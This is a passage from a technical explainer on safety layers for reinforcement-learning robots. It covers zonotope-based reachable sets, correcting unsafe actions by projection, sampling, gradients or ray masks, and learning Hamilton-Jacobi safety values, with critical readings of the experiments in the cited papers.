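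A simplified safe set has to lie inside the original. Suppose a designer can use only one binary factor for the room with the pillar, and therefore at most two convex pieces. The left and right strips cover 80 of the 96 square metres, but they do not touch, so a layer that keeps the robot inside them also prevents it from changing sides. The left and upper strips cover only 64 square metres, but they can be more useful because the robot can move between them.

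### Keeping the curve with polynomial zonotopes

Hybrid zonotopes have flat sides, so they need many pieces to approximate a curve. If the pillar is round with a radius of 1 metre, a polygon around it needs 23 sides to stay within 1 centimetre of the pillar's edge. The free floor outside this polygon consists of 23 overlapping convex regions, one per side, so a path over ten time steps can follow up to 23¹⁰ (about 4 × 10¹³) sequences of regions.

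Polynomial zonotopes can follow curves because their factors can be multiplied together:

P = {c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ ⋯ αᵣ^Eᵣᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼhⱼ : every αₖ and βⱼ lies between −1 and 1}.

The exponents E are whole numbers. The factors α can appear in several terms and be raised to higher powers, so researchers call them dependent. Each independent factor β appears in only one term, by itself, as in an ordinary zonotope.

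Suppose a car drives straight for one second at 5 m/s, with a heading of up to 0.4 radians to either side. If the heading is 0.4α, with α between −1 and 1, the car ends up at about (5 − 0.4α², 2α). The error of this approximation is at most 0.006 metres forwards and 0.054 metres sideways, and two independent factors can cover it. Because α determines both coordinates, the set follows the arc of possible end positions. If α² had its own independent factor, the arc would become a rectangle that includes the point (5, 2). That point is 5.39 metres from the start, so the car cannot reach it in one second.

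If the system model is polynomial, a program can get an exact result by substituting one polynomial into another, but the number of terms grows quickly. A quadratic model can double the degree at every step, so the degree can reach 32 after five steps. A polynomial of that degree can have up to 561 terms with 2 factors and about 21 billion with 12. Programs therefore have to replace small terms with an enclosure that uses independent factors, which makes the set larger.

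A polynomial zonotope is always connected, because its factors can vary continuously between any two sets of values, but it can have a hole. For example, (α², α³ − α) traces a closed loop as α runs from −1 to 1, and adding a small square with two independent factors thickens the loop into a ring.

### Why checking a curved set is hard

*On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo et al., 2023) proves that deciding whether a polynomial zonotope touches an obstacle is NP-hard, even if the obstacle has a single flat face and each of the zonotope's terms multiplies only two factors.

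Finding how far a polynomial zonotope extends towards a flat obstacle is NP-hard. The proof uses the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as few connections as possible run within a group. Each point gets a factor between −1 and 1, and each connection adds half the product of its two points' factors to a sum. The sum is smallest when every factor is −1 or 1 and as many connected pairs as possible have opposite signs, so the signs give the best grouping. For three points that are all connected to each other, the minimum is −1/2, because at least one pair must share a sign. Finding how far a polynomial zonotope extends can require minimising such a sum, so an algorithm that did this quickly for every polynomial zonotope would also solve the grouping problem quickly.

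To check whether a polynomial zonotope intersects an obstacle, programs first enclose the set in an ordinary zonotope by treating every term as independent. If this larger set misses the obstacle, so does the original. Otherwise, the program tests a point of the original set. If that point is not in the obstacle, the program splits the range of one factor in half and repeats the procedure for both parts. In an example by Huang and colleagues, x + y is at least 2 everywhere in the set but can be as low as −2 in the enclosing zonotope. The first enclosure would therefore intersect an obstacle with x + y ≤ 0, even though the original set does not.

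Splitting can make the enclosure worse at first. The initial enclosure of α² is exactly its range, the interval from 0 to 1. After one split, the enclosure of each half extends from −1/4 to 1. The initial error also has no general limit. The polynomial 16α⁵ − 20α³ + 5α stays between −1 and 1, but treating its terms as independent gives the interval from −41 to 41.

Huang and colleagues prove that the enclosures converge to the true set if the program keeps splitting every dependent factor. But convergence can be extremely slow. With 50 dependent factors, splitting each factor once in every part produces 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) parts. If each term multiplies two factors, their bound guarantees only that these splits reduce the largest possible error by a quarter. In a test with about 50 dependent factors, the enclosure was still far from the true boundary after more than an hour.

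Polynomial zonotopes may still work for small problems despite this result, and Kochdumper and colleagues use them to project unsafe actions onto safe ones. But the result means that the time for a check depends on the number of dependent factors, so a designer who needs an answer within a fixed time has to limit the splitting and treat undecided cases as unsafe.

### Curved sets in several pieces

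In *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes*, Xie, Zhang and Alanwar (2025) combine polynomial terms with binary factors and equations. With three binary factors, one description can represent eight shifted copies of a curved set. They also give formulas for intersections and unions, which makes it possible to follow a nonlinear system that switches between modes.

Constrained polynomial zonotopes, which have polynomial equations but no binary factors, can represent sets with separate pieces. The paper argues that they cannot, but its own definition allows the equation α² = 1, which restricts α to −1 and 1 and so makes it a binary factor. Hybrid polynomial zonotopes therefore do not describe any additional sets. Their advantage is that the binary choices are explicit, so a solver can branch on them directly.

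The test system had two state variables and two quadratic modes and ran for five time steps, which is too small a test to show how well the method would work for a drone or a robot arm. Polynomial zonotopes are a special case of the sets the method uses, so the hardness result by Huang and colleagues applies here too, and the solver must also handle the binary factors.

Exact set-based methods still cannot practically compute a robust safe set for a drone with twelve state variables among several obstacles. The obstacles require binary factors, the nonlinear dynamics require polynomial terms, and the disturbances require an inner approximation at every backward step. A designer can simplify any of these, for example by planning with a linear model, but then has to add a margin for the difference between the simplified model and the real drone.

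### Using a small grid only where it is needed

Another way to limit the computation is to use a grid only near the current state. El-Hajj, van Beers and Solanki (2025), in *ZonoReach*, combine zonotopes with HJ reachability to steer a system to a target:

1. Approximate the dynamics around the current state with a linear model.
2. Use zonotopes to compute the states the system can reach over a short horizon.
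3. Pick the reachable state closest to the target as an intermediate goal.
4. Solve the HJ equation on a small grid around that goal, and use the result to choose the control for the next few time steps.
5. Repeat until the system reaches the target.

For a mass on a line, the ZonoReach controller took 1.58 seconds to reach the target, close to the optimum of 1.54 seconds. For an inverted pendulum, it took 0.54 seconds, while two versions of a standard predictive controller took 0.96 and 1.0 seconds. The pendulum comparison favours ZonoReach because it minimises time, whereas the predictive controllers minimised a cost based on distance from the target.

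ZonoReach is not a safety layer. El-Hajj and colleagues do not model disturbances or prove a safety guarantee, and their program is too slow to run in real time. The algorithm also has no step for avoiding obstacles. In the room with the pillar, a robot on the left with a target on the right would head straight for the pillar. Removing the pillar from the reachable set would not be enough, because the remaining state closest to the target could be right in front of the pillar, and the robot would stop there.

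A local grid could be useful for safety if the computation treats every state outside it as a failure, just as a robot can treat everything beyond its sensor range as an obstacle. Apart from numerical errors, this would give an inner approximation of the safe set, but it would leave out every state from which the robot cannot stop before the edge of the grid. Even with 21 points per axis, a local grid for a system with twelve state variables needs about 7 × 10¹⁵ values. El-Hajj and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with the Hopf–Lax formula, which for some systems gives the value at a single state by solving an optimisation problem.

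## Correcting the agent's action when the safe actions are not convex

At each time step, a safety layer only has to find one safe action for the current state, preferably close to the one the agent proposed, so it does not always need a description of the whole safe set. The action space usually has fewer dimensions than the state space. For example, a quadrotor with twelve state variables may have only three action variables, all target speeds.

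Obstacles make the search for a safe action difficult. A robot in front of a pillar can safely steer left or right but not drive straight ahead, so its set of safe actions is not convex. Published safety layers try random actions, shift the action in small steps, use an optimisation solver to choose a side, or restrict the agent to a convex set of actions from the start.

### Why the corrected action can jump

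Suppose a robot drives towards a pillar and will hit it unless it steers at least 10 degrees to the left or right. If the agent proposes 1 degree to either side, projection returns 10 degrees to that same side. Two proposals that differ by only 2 degrees, one on each side, therefore give results that differ by 20 degrees. If the agent proposes exactly 0 degrees, both results are equally close.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) assumes that the safe action set is convex, so every action the agent proposes has exactly one closest safe action. No weaker assumption would guarantee this, because Bunt and Motzkin proved in the 1930s that for every closed non-convex set, some point has more than one closest point in the set.

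Other correction rules have the same problem. Suppose a layer leaves safe actions unchanged, such as steering 20 degrees to the left or 20 degrees to the right. As the proposed angle moves gradually from one to the other, the corrected angle must jump across the unsafe range. A continuous rule would have to exclude one side or change some safe actions.

A jump can stop the robot from making progress, although the correction is still safe. If the agent's proposals fluctuate around 0 degrees, the robot alternates between swerving left and right until it has to brake. A layer can reduce this by favoring the side it chose at the previous step.

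### Trying random movements

The simplest search works for a safe action set of any shape, because it only tests individual actions. *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020) describes such a layer:

1. Before training, compute the forward reachable set for a whole family of movements, each described by a few numbers. Include the robot's possible deviations from the planned movement.
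2. Let the agent pick a movement from this family. Take the part of the reachable set that belongs to it and check whether this part touches an obstacle.
3. If it does, draw random alternatives, sort them by distance from the agent's choice, and use the first one that passes the check.
4. If none passes, continue the previous plan, which ends with the robot at a standstill.

Step 2 is quick because the layer reuses the existing reachable set instead of computing a new one. If the set is a zonotope, some of its factors represent the choice of movement. Fixing these factors to the values for one movement leaves a much smaller zonotope for that movement.

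For a drone, the agent chooses a peak speed in each of the three spatial dimensions. The drone reaches these speeds after 1.5 seconds and brakes to a stop over the next 1.5. Suppose it is flying towards a wall at a steady 2 m/s. With the smooth speed profile that Kochdumper and colleagues give for this model, the stopping distance is 0.75 times the current speed plus 1.5 times the peak speed. If the wall is 6 metres away, the agent can choose a peak speed of up to 3 m/s towards it, ignoring the drone's size and tracking errors.

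Sampling works well when a movement has few parameters. If 5% of choices are safe, the chance that 100 independent random samples all miss them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But suppose a plan consists of eight time steps with two inputs each, and each of these 16 numbers has to lie in a particular half of its range. Then only one plan in 65,536 is safe, and 1,000 samples have a 98.5% chance of missing every safe plan.

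RTS avoids this by using only a few parameters, but the robot can then perform only movements from the chosen family. The layer cannot find a safe swerve outside that family, no matter how many samples it draws.

### Pushing the reachable set off the obstacles

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* presents the Black-box Reachability-based Safety Layer (BRSL). BRSL uses gradients to correct a plan, so it can adjust the action at each time step separately instead of choosing from a small family of movements.

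BRSL needs no equations of motion. It fits a linear model around each planned state using recorded data, which in the tests covered 500 time steps with random inputs. It then enlarges the predicted set to allow for noise, the model's errors on the recorded data and its possible errors between the data points. This last allowance depends on an estimate of how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to another. If the estimate is too low, the safety guarantee fails.

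To check for a collision, BRSL takes a reachable set and an obstacle, both described as constrained zonotopes, and solves a linear program:

v* = the smallest v for which the two sets have a point in common when all their factors may range from −v to v.

For ordinary zonotopes, this means scaling both sets about their centres until they just touch. The original sets intersect if and only if v* is at most 1.

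Suppose the pillar occupies the sideways positions from −1 to 1 metre, and the reachable set extends 0.5 metres to either side of its centre y when the robot draws level with the pillar. Then v* = |y|/1.5. At y = 0.3, v* is 0.2, so the plan leads to a collision. The gradient of v* points to the right, so moving y that way increases v*, and beyond 1.5 metres the robot is clear of the pillar.

The correction repeats the following steps:

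1. Compute the reachable sets for the current plan.
2. Solve the linear program for a set that hits an obstacle, and calculate how v* changes with the action.
3. Change the action a little in the direction that increases v*, and move it back into the permitted range if necessary.
4. Stop when no set touches an obstacle and the plan ends with the robot at a standstill.

If this does not succeed within the time limit, the robot falls back on its previous safe plan. It therefore has a safe plan at every step, provided it starts with one.

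A search that takes small steps can miss a safe plan that exists. Suppose a wall also stands from 1.5 to 4 metres to the right. For this wall, v* = |y − 2.75|/1.75. Avoiding the pillar moves the reachable set to the right, and avoiding the wall moves it back to the left. At y ≈ 1.27, both values of v* are about 0.85, and a small step in either direction lowers one of them. The robot could pass safely on the left of the pillar, at any y below −1.5. But to get there from y = 0.3, the search would first have to move towards the middle of the pillar, where v* falls to 0.

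The robot then brakes, so it stays safe but does not reach its goal. Starting the search from several plans would make this less likely but would take more time. Kochdumper and colleagues also criticise BRSL because it has to recompute the reachable sets after every change to the plan.

The BRSL paper compares the layer with RTS in simulation on a Turtlebot, which is a small wheeled robot, and on a quadrotor. It also includes the same learning algorithm without a safety layer:

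| | BRSL | RTS | No safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot: goal reached | 57% | 52% | 42% |
| Turtlebot: collisions | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Turtlebot: mean computing time | 50 ms | 101 ms | 10 ms |
| Quadrotor: goal reached | 76% | 66% | 54% |
| Quadrotor: collisions | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| Quadrotor: mean computing time | 60 ms | 261 ms | 21 ms |

Both robots choose a new action every 100 milliseconds. BRSL is fast enough for this on average, but RTS is not. The paper explains that RTS converts zonotopes into lists of flat faces, which takes longer as the number of generators grows. The linear program avoids this conversion.

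Since the Turtlebot never crashed with BRSL, the 43% of attempts that missed the goal presumably ran out of time. The paper does not report how many of them got stuck between obstacles as described above. For the unprotected quadrotor, the goal and crash rates add up to 113%, although every attempt ends as soon as the robot reaches the goal or crashes. The two rates may come from different sets of attempts.

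In another test, a six-rotor drone had to fly through checkpoints in wind. BRSL had no collisions, whereas RTS had collisions in 2% of cases. The recorded data for BRSL came from flights in the same wind. The RTS model may not have accounted for the wind, in which case its guarantee did not apply. The test therefore shows that an accurate model matters, but it gives little evidence about whether gradients or random samples are better at finding safe actions.

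### Letting a solver choose the side

BRSL's gradient steps are meant only to move the plan clear of obstacles, not to keep it close to the agent's proposal. Kochdumper and colleagues instead search directly for the safe action closest to the proposal. Each flat face of an obstacle yields its own set of safe actions. Since the reachable set is a polynomial zonotope with the actions as its factors, a polynomial inequality describes each of these sets, and binary variables select which inequality has to hold.

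They illustrate this with a system that has two state variables and two inputs:

ẋ₁ = 4 + 2x₂u₁ + w₁ and ẋ₂ = 1.7 + u₁u₂.

The dots denote rates of change, and w₁ is a disturbance of at most 0.01. The system starts at (0, 0), and the layer picks inputs that stay constant for one second, with u₁ between −1 and 0 and u₂ between 0 and 2. The factors α₁ and α₂ represent these ranges: u₁ = −0.5 + 0.5α₁ and u₂ = 1 + α₂. After one second, the reachable set is

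x₁ = 3.4 + 0.34α₁ + 0.25α₂ − 0.49α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ + 0.1β,

x₂ = 1.2 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ + 0.5α₁α₂.

The factor β covers the disturbance and the approximation errors. The unsafe set consists of the states where both 4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 14 and x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 8. An action is therefore safe if it keeps 4x₁ + x₂ below 14 for every β, or keeps x₁ + 4x₂ below 8 for every β. Inserting the reachable set gives two conditions:

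- Region A: 1.86α₁ + 0.5α₂ − 1.46α₁α₂ + α₁² + α₁²α₂ ≤ −1.2
- Region B: 2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ + 1.51α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ ≤ −0.3

The agent proposes (α₁, α₂) = (0.3, 0). The left-hand sides are then 0.65 and 0.72, so the action is in neither region. The paper gives (0.04, 0.2) as the closest safe action, but its left-hand side for region B is −0.24, which slightly violates the condition, probably because the printed coefficients are rounded. With the printed coefficients, the closest safe action is about (0.01, 0.19), which is 0.34 from the proposal. The closest action in region A is 0.86 away, so the solver should choose region B.

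The two regions overlap, but their union is not convex, so the correction can jump here too. If the agent proposes (0.3, −0.48), the closest safe action is about (−0.17, −0.05), in region B. If it proposes (0.3, −0.49), the closest is about (−0.30, −0.71), in region A.

Polynomial inequalities with binary variables can take long to solve. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore offer a faster version that encloses the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary one. This replaces each nonlinear term with its worst possible value. In region A, the three nonlinear terms can add up to 1.46 + 1 + 1 = 3.46, so the condition becomes

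1.86α₁ + 0.5α₂ ≤ −4.66.

The left-hand side is never below −2.36, so region A disappears entirely. The condition for region B becomes

2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ ≤ −2.31,

and the closest action that satisfies it is about (−0.53, 0.62). The correction grows from 0.34 to 1.03.

The faster version also measures the correction as the sum of the changes to the two factors instead of the straight-line distance. With this measure, the solver would change only α₁, from 0.3 to about −0.99, a straight-line distance of 1.29. Both simplified corrections are safe but three to four times as large as necessary. Kochdumper and colleagues limit this excess by first checking the agent's action against the original inequalities and correcting it only if it fails.

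The paper states that mixed-integer optimisation, unlike random sampling, always finds the smallest correction. The faster version guarantees this only for the simplified problem. The polynomial version uses the BONMIN solver, which guarantees the best solution only if the inequalities use convex functions. Products such as α₁α₂ are not convex, so the solver could return a safe action that is not the closest to the agent's original action.

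### How the solver performed in experiments

Kochdumper and colleagues tested their layer on a physical model car, on a single track with an obstacle. The car had a laser scanner and a top speed of 0.5 m/s, and the agent had trained in simulation on four similar tracks. The car drove into the obstacle without the layer, but avoided it and reached the goal with the layer. Each correction took 0.14 seconds on average, during which the car could travel up to 7 centimetres.

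A larger test used 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios:

| | Collisions | Goal reached | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 10 | 1,907 | – |
| Safety layer | 0 | 1,925 | 0.043 s |
| Safety layer with similar constraints merged | 0 | 1,924 | 0.035 s |

Here the layer prevented all ten collisions and helped the agent reach the goal slightly more often. But each plan covered only 0.8 seconds, and a car driving at 50 km/h needs about 1.7 seconds to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s². A plan could therefore pass the check and still end in a state where a crash is unavoidable. Kochdumper and colleagues note that guaranteeing safety beyond the end of the plan requires a separate failsafe planner, or plans that always end in a safe stop.

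On a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, each correction took only 0.004 seconds, even with the original polynomial inequalities. The quadrotor has six state variables, more than either car, but its safe region was convex, so the solver needed no binary variables.

The same experiment tested an agent that was penalised for unsafe behaviour. This agent needed 2 million training steps, compared with 400,000 for the agent with the layer, and still violated the limits after training. The desired flight path ran partly through the unsafe region, so following it closely conflicted with staying safe.

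Kochdumper and colleagues compared their layer with RTS on a drone that had to fly through 100 simulated tunnels with random boxes. Both layers used the same trained agent and corrected 5,078 of 5,760 actions. The average correction was 1.13 m/s with their layer, about 7% smaller than the 1.22 m/s with RTS. They argue that smaller corrections make the agent more likely to complete its task, but they do not report how often it did so with either layer.

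The drone used the simple movement model described above, in which its position depends linearly on the chosen peak speeds. Polynomial terms could therefore add little, and the result is mainly a comparison between a solver and random sampling.

The computing times in these papers cannot be used to rank the methods, because the researchers used different robots, computers and solvers, and did not time the same work. Kochdumper and colleagues computed the reachable sets in advance and report only the time for solving the optimisation problem, whereas BRSL computes its reachable sets while the robot moves. The direct comparisons with RTS are more informative, although both come from researchers proposing a competing method.

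### Allowing only a convex set of actions

A designer can avoid binary variables by making sure that the safe action set is convex. Walter and colleagues prove that the set is convex if the model is linear in the action, with a noise zonotope covering its errors, and the safe set for the next state is a zonotope. The averaging argument that shows a linear system's safe set is convex also applies here, so the result holds for any convex safe set and any convex range of available actions.

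When the constraints on safe actions are linear, the closest safe action is unique, and the layer can find it with a quadratic program that minimises the squared distance to the agent's action. Computers solve such problems quickly and reliably, without getting stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle.

A convex safe set covers only one side of a pillar, so the layer excludes the other side before it receives the agent's action.

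*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar choice. Its layer learns a range of possible linear models from recorded data and looks for a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's. It encloses each reachable set in a box and requires this box to lie inside a larger box of free space. This makes the check simple, but the part of the free space that the larger box covers must be chosen beforehand.

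Kochdumper and colleagues suggest that a layer could also compute the non-convex safe action set and keep only its largest convex part. This lets the choice of side depend on the robot's current situation, but the largest part may not contain the safe action closest to the agent's.

### Moving actions towards the centre

Projection moves many different unsafe actions to the same point on the boundary of the safe set. The ray mask, which Walter and colleagues adapt from earlier work, keeps these actions apart. It draws a ray from the centre of the safe action set through the agent's action and shrinks all the available actions on this ray until they fit into the safe set:

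corrected action = c + (λ/λ_max) · λ_safe · d.

Here c is the centre and d is the unit vector in the direction of the ray. The agent's action is at distance λ from the centre, the last available action is at λ_max, and the last safe action is at λ_safe.

The robot described at the beginning can brake or accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and has to brake at 1 m/s² or harder to be safe, so the centre of its safe set is braking at 1.5 m/s². If the agent's action is to brake at 0.5 m/s², λ = 1, λ_max = 3.5 and λ_safe = 0.5, and the corrected action is to brake at 1.36 m/s².

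The linear ray mask also changes actions that are already safe. Walter and colleagues therefore propose a hyperbolic version, which replaces λ/λ_max with tanh(λ/λ_safe)/tanh(λ_max/λ_safe). The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1. Safe actions near the centre therefore change little, and most unsafe actions end up close to the boundary. The table gives braking rates in m/s², with negative numbers for acceleration:

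| Agent's action | Projection | Linear ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 (unsafe) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (unsafe) | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| 1.1 (safe) | 1.10 | 1.44 | 1.17 |

The ray mask only needs the safe set to be star-shaped, whereas the quadratic program needs it to be convex. A star-shaped set contains the whole segment from its centre to each of its points. The union of the two overlapping regions in the example by Kochdumper and colleagues is star-shaped if the centre is at (−0.9, −0.35). The linear ray mask would move the agent's action from (0.3, 0) to about (−0.52, −0.24). This correction of 0.86 is much larger than the 0.34 for projection, but it does not jump when the agent's action changes slightly.

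For the robot in front of the pillar, the safe steering angles form two separate ranges. No centre has straight lines to both ranges that stay within the safe set, so the ray mask would have to exclude one range.

### What projection does to learning

Many learning algorithms train a policy together with a critic, a neural network that estimates the total reward following an action. Training moves the policy's actions in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Projection can keep the agent from finding this direction.

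Suppose an agent chooses two numbers, and an action is safe if the first number is at most 1. Projection moves both (1.5, 0.5) and (3, 0.5) to (1, 0.5), so both earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this effect action aliasing. If the best action is (0.2, 0.9), an agent that proposes (3, 0.5) can learn to raise the second number. But changing the first number slightly doesn't affect the reward, so the agent gets no signal to lower it.

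Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including the projection in training:

- Treating it as part of the environment means that the critic learns the value of the agent's original, possibly unsafe action. A perfect critic would give the same value to all actions that projection moves to the same point. A real critic makes errors, and these can leave a slope for the policy to follow.
- Treating it as part of the policy means that the critic only learns the value of safe actions. The program then calculates how the projected action changes with the original one. Perpendicular to the boundary this change is exactly zero, so that part of the learning signal always disappears.

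In principle, both approaches can achieve the same maximum reward. Markgraf and colleagues prove that even the training updates are identical for algorithms that sample actions from a probability distribution and use a critic that estimates the value of states only. The approaches differ for algorithms whose policy always picks the same action in a given state.

They tested one such algorithm, TD3, on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a household energy system and a robot navigating around obstacles. Treating the projection as part of the environment worked clearly better than treating it as part of the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. Several runs with the projection in the policy failed to converge.

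A penalty for the size of the correction can restore the missing signal. When the projection is part of the environment, the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward. When it is part of the policy, the designer can add the squared correction to the training loss. This moves the agent's proposals to the edge of the safe set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues therefore also train a separate critic to predict future corrections, which can move the proposals into the interior.

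With these changes, on every task, at least one version with the projection in the policy matched or outperformed the version with the projection in the environment. Training with the projection in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long. Markgraf and colleagues tried four strengths for each penalty and compared only the best results, so a designer may need to tune the penalty strength to reproduce them.

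Walter and colleagues studied an algorithm that calculates gradients through a simulator, which makes it especially sensitive to a missing signal. On the quadrotor, the average score was −157 without a layer, −251 with the linear ray mask and −333 with projection, where scores closer to 0 are better. With a penalty for corrections, projection did about as well as training without a layer. The hyperbolic ray mask with the same penalty gave the best results of any layer.

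The hyperbolic ray mask performed worse without the penalty, even though it always leaves some gradient. The braking example suggests that this is because the gradient can be too small to be of much use. At an action of 0.5 m/s², a small change in the proposal changes the corrected action by 7% of that amount. At −2 m/s², this falls to about 0.0003%.

Another of their comparisons suggests that smooth corrections help learning more than rare ones. They tested two ways of finding the centre for the ray mask. One changed both safe and unsafe actions and gave a smooth correction, while the other changed only unsafe ones. On the quadrotor, the smooth version scored −251 and the other scored −432.

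The layers slowed training considerably. On the pendulum, computation took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long with projection and 7.5 to 9.9 times as long with the ray mask.

All these learning experiments used convex safe action sets, so they do not show how agents handle jumps in the corrected action. For example, an agent that always steers slightly to the right of a pillar's middle gets the same correction when its proposal changes slightly. If the left side leads to a higher reward, the gradient does not point there, and the agent discovers it only if a random action crosses the middle. Penalizing corrections does not solve this, because the penalty pushes the agent towards the nearest safe side even if the other side is better for the task.

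## Learning the Hamilton-Jacobi value function instead of computing it

A neural network can replace the HJ grid. It takes a state as input and outputs an estimate of V, so it can still describe a safe set with holes and separate pieces, but it stores only its weights instead of a value for every grid point. For six state variables, a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons has about 1,300 weights, while the grid with 91 points per axis has 5.7 × 10¹¹ values. By the earlier counting argument, the network works only if the true safe set is fairly simple.

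A designer can train the network on the agent's experience without a model of the machine, or use a model to train it on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation itself.

### A Bellman equation for safety

Without disturbances, the grid update described earlier settles at values that satisfy

V(s) = max{h(s), min_a V(s′)}.

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually learn values by repeatedly moving the left side of such an equation towards the right side. This can fail because the equation has many solutions. For example, if h never exceeds 1, setting V to 5 in every state solves it, since max{h(s), 5} is always 5. The grid method avoids these false solutions by starting from V = h, but a network with random initial weights can get stuck near a false solution.

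In 2019, Fisac, Lugovoy and others therefore introduced the discounted safety Bellman equation, which Ganai and colleagues give as

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), min_a V(s′)}.

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies the equation to humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends now and only the current violation counts.

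The discount makes the update a contraction, meaning it brings any two estimates of V closer together. Suppose two estimates differ by at most D in any state. Taking the minimum over actions or the maximum with h(s) cannot increase this bound. Multiplying by γ reduces it to γD, and adding (1 − γ)h(s) to both estimates leaves their difference unchanged. The equation therefore has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point. With γ = 0.9, 44 updates of all states remove 99% of the initial error.

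### Two updates by hand

A robot stands at A, where h = −2, and can either stay there or roll to B. At B, h = −1, but the robot can no longer stop and rolls into an obstacle at C, where h = 1 and it remains. Starting from V = 0 everywhere, with γ = 0.9, the updates give:

| State | h | After one update | After two updates | After many updates | True V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −0.20 | −0.38 | −2 | −2 |
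| B | −1 | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first update for B is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × max{−1, 0} = −0.1, so B still looks safe. By the second update C has the value 1, so B's value becomes −0.1 + 0.9 × max{−1, 1} = 0.8. The second update for A is −0.2 + 0.9 × max{−2, min(−0.2, −0.1)} = −0.38, where the minimum, −0.2, comes from staying at A.

The value of B settles at 0.8 instead of 1. This is harmless here, but the gap grows with the distance from the crash. If the robot has to roll through several states like B before crashing, the value n steps before the crash is 2 × 0.9ⁿ − 1. This is 0.06 at six steps and −0.04 at seven, so the equation labels the state seven steps away safe although a crash is certain. With γ = 0.99, this error first appears at 69 steps.

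The discounted equation averages the correct right-hand side with h(s), which is never larger than that right-hand side, so its solution never exceeds the true V. Even an exact solution therefore gives an outer approximation of the maximal safe set, which is dangerous because it can include unsafe states. Moving γ closer to 1 reduces the error but slows convergence.

Discounting only the future term, as in V(s) = max{h(s), γ min_a V(s′)}, keeps V positive in every unsafe state. But V is then 0 in every state from which the robot can stay safe forever, so a tiny error in the network can change a state's label. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes an update that is a contraction and still keeps the boundary of the set in the right place. In numerical experiments, its results agree closely with HJ solutions.

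*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards the agent for reaching a base set without a violation on the way. Arriving after T steps has value βᵀ, with β below 1, so later arrivals have smaller but still positive values. The sign is therefore correct in theory, but with β = 0.9, an arrival after 100 steps has a value of only 0.00003, which a network could easily fail to distinguish from 0.

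### Using the learned value as a constraint

The algorithm learns V from experience by training a second critic alongside the reward critic. The update uses only the state, action, violation h and next state recorded at each step. A safety layer can then block actions whose estimated value is too high. *CrossSafe* (2026) studies layers of this kind that work across different robot bodies.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (RCRL) has no separate layer and builds the value into the agent's training. Its critic V_h estimates the worst violation under the agent's current policy, and V_r estimates the reward. Training looks for

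min_π max_λ E[−V_r(s) + λ(s)V_h(s)],

where E is the average over starting states and λ(s) is a penalty weight that another network learns for each state. The weight rises wherever the policy leads to a violation. In states where a violation is unavoidable, it rises to a fixed cap, and the policy then mainly tries to make the worst violation small. This differs from the fixed penalty discussed at the beginning because the designer does not have to guess how large the penalty should be.

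In the main experiment, a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane had to follow a circle while staying between heights of 0.5 and 1.5, although parts of the circle lay outside these limits. Five algorithms were compared, with five training runs each. After training, the RCRL agent never violated the limits and followed the circle closely wherever they allowed it. An agent with a hand-designed safety function also never violated them, but it only flew horizontally because the function classified even moderate vertical speeds as unsafe. Two agents that used a fixed penalty or a limit on average cost earned more reward by leaving the permitted range.

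The RCRL agent broke the limits early in training, partly because it explores the edge of the safe set. The method also depends on such violations. In the example above, the critic cannot learn that B is unsafe until the robot has rolled into C. RCRL therefore suits training in simulation rather than on a machine that must never crash.

### Learning the probability of a violation

RCRL assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If chance plays a role, almost every state may carry some risk. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore introduces an algorithm called RESPO, which learns p(s), the probability that a violation will occur even under a safest policy. Training looks for

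min_π max_λ E[(1 − p(s))(−V_r(s) + λV_c(s)) + p(s)V_c(s)].

Where p is small, the agent mostly pursues reward under a safety constraint, and where p is large, it mostly reduces violations. V_c is the discounted sum of all violations. RCRL uses only the worst violation, so after a violation of size 3, it treats returning to safety at once the same as committing violations of size 1 forever. RESPO distinguishes the two because their discounted sums are 3 and 12 when γ = 0.9.

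The discount also lowers p. If a violation is certain but n steps away, RESPO's update gives p = γⁿ instead of 1. With γ = 0.99 and n = 69, the algorithm treats a certain violation as a risk of about 50%.

The experiments compared RESPO with seven other safety methods and one unconstrained algorithm, on simulated robots with up to 76 observed values. In one task, the robot had to reach certain buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, fixed hazards and the wrong buttons. RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO in this task but committed more than three times as many violations. In a running task, RESPO earned the most reward of the safety methods and committed no violations, though it committed some in other tasks.

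Both methods come with proofs that training converges to a locally optimal policy. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and that the parts of each method learn at suitably different speeds. They do not establish how accurate a network is after a particular training run.

### What 112 dimensions means

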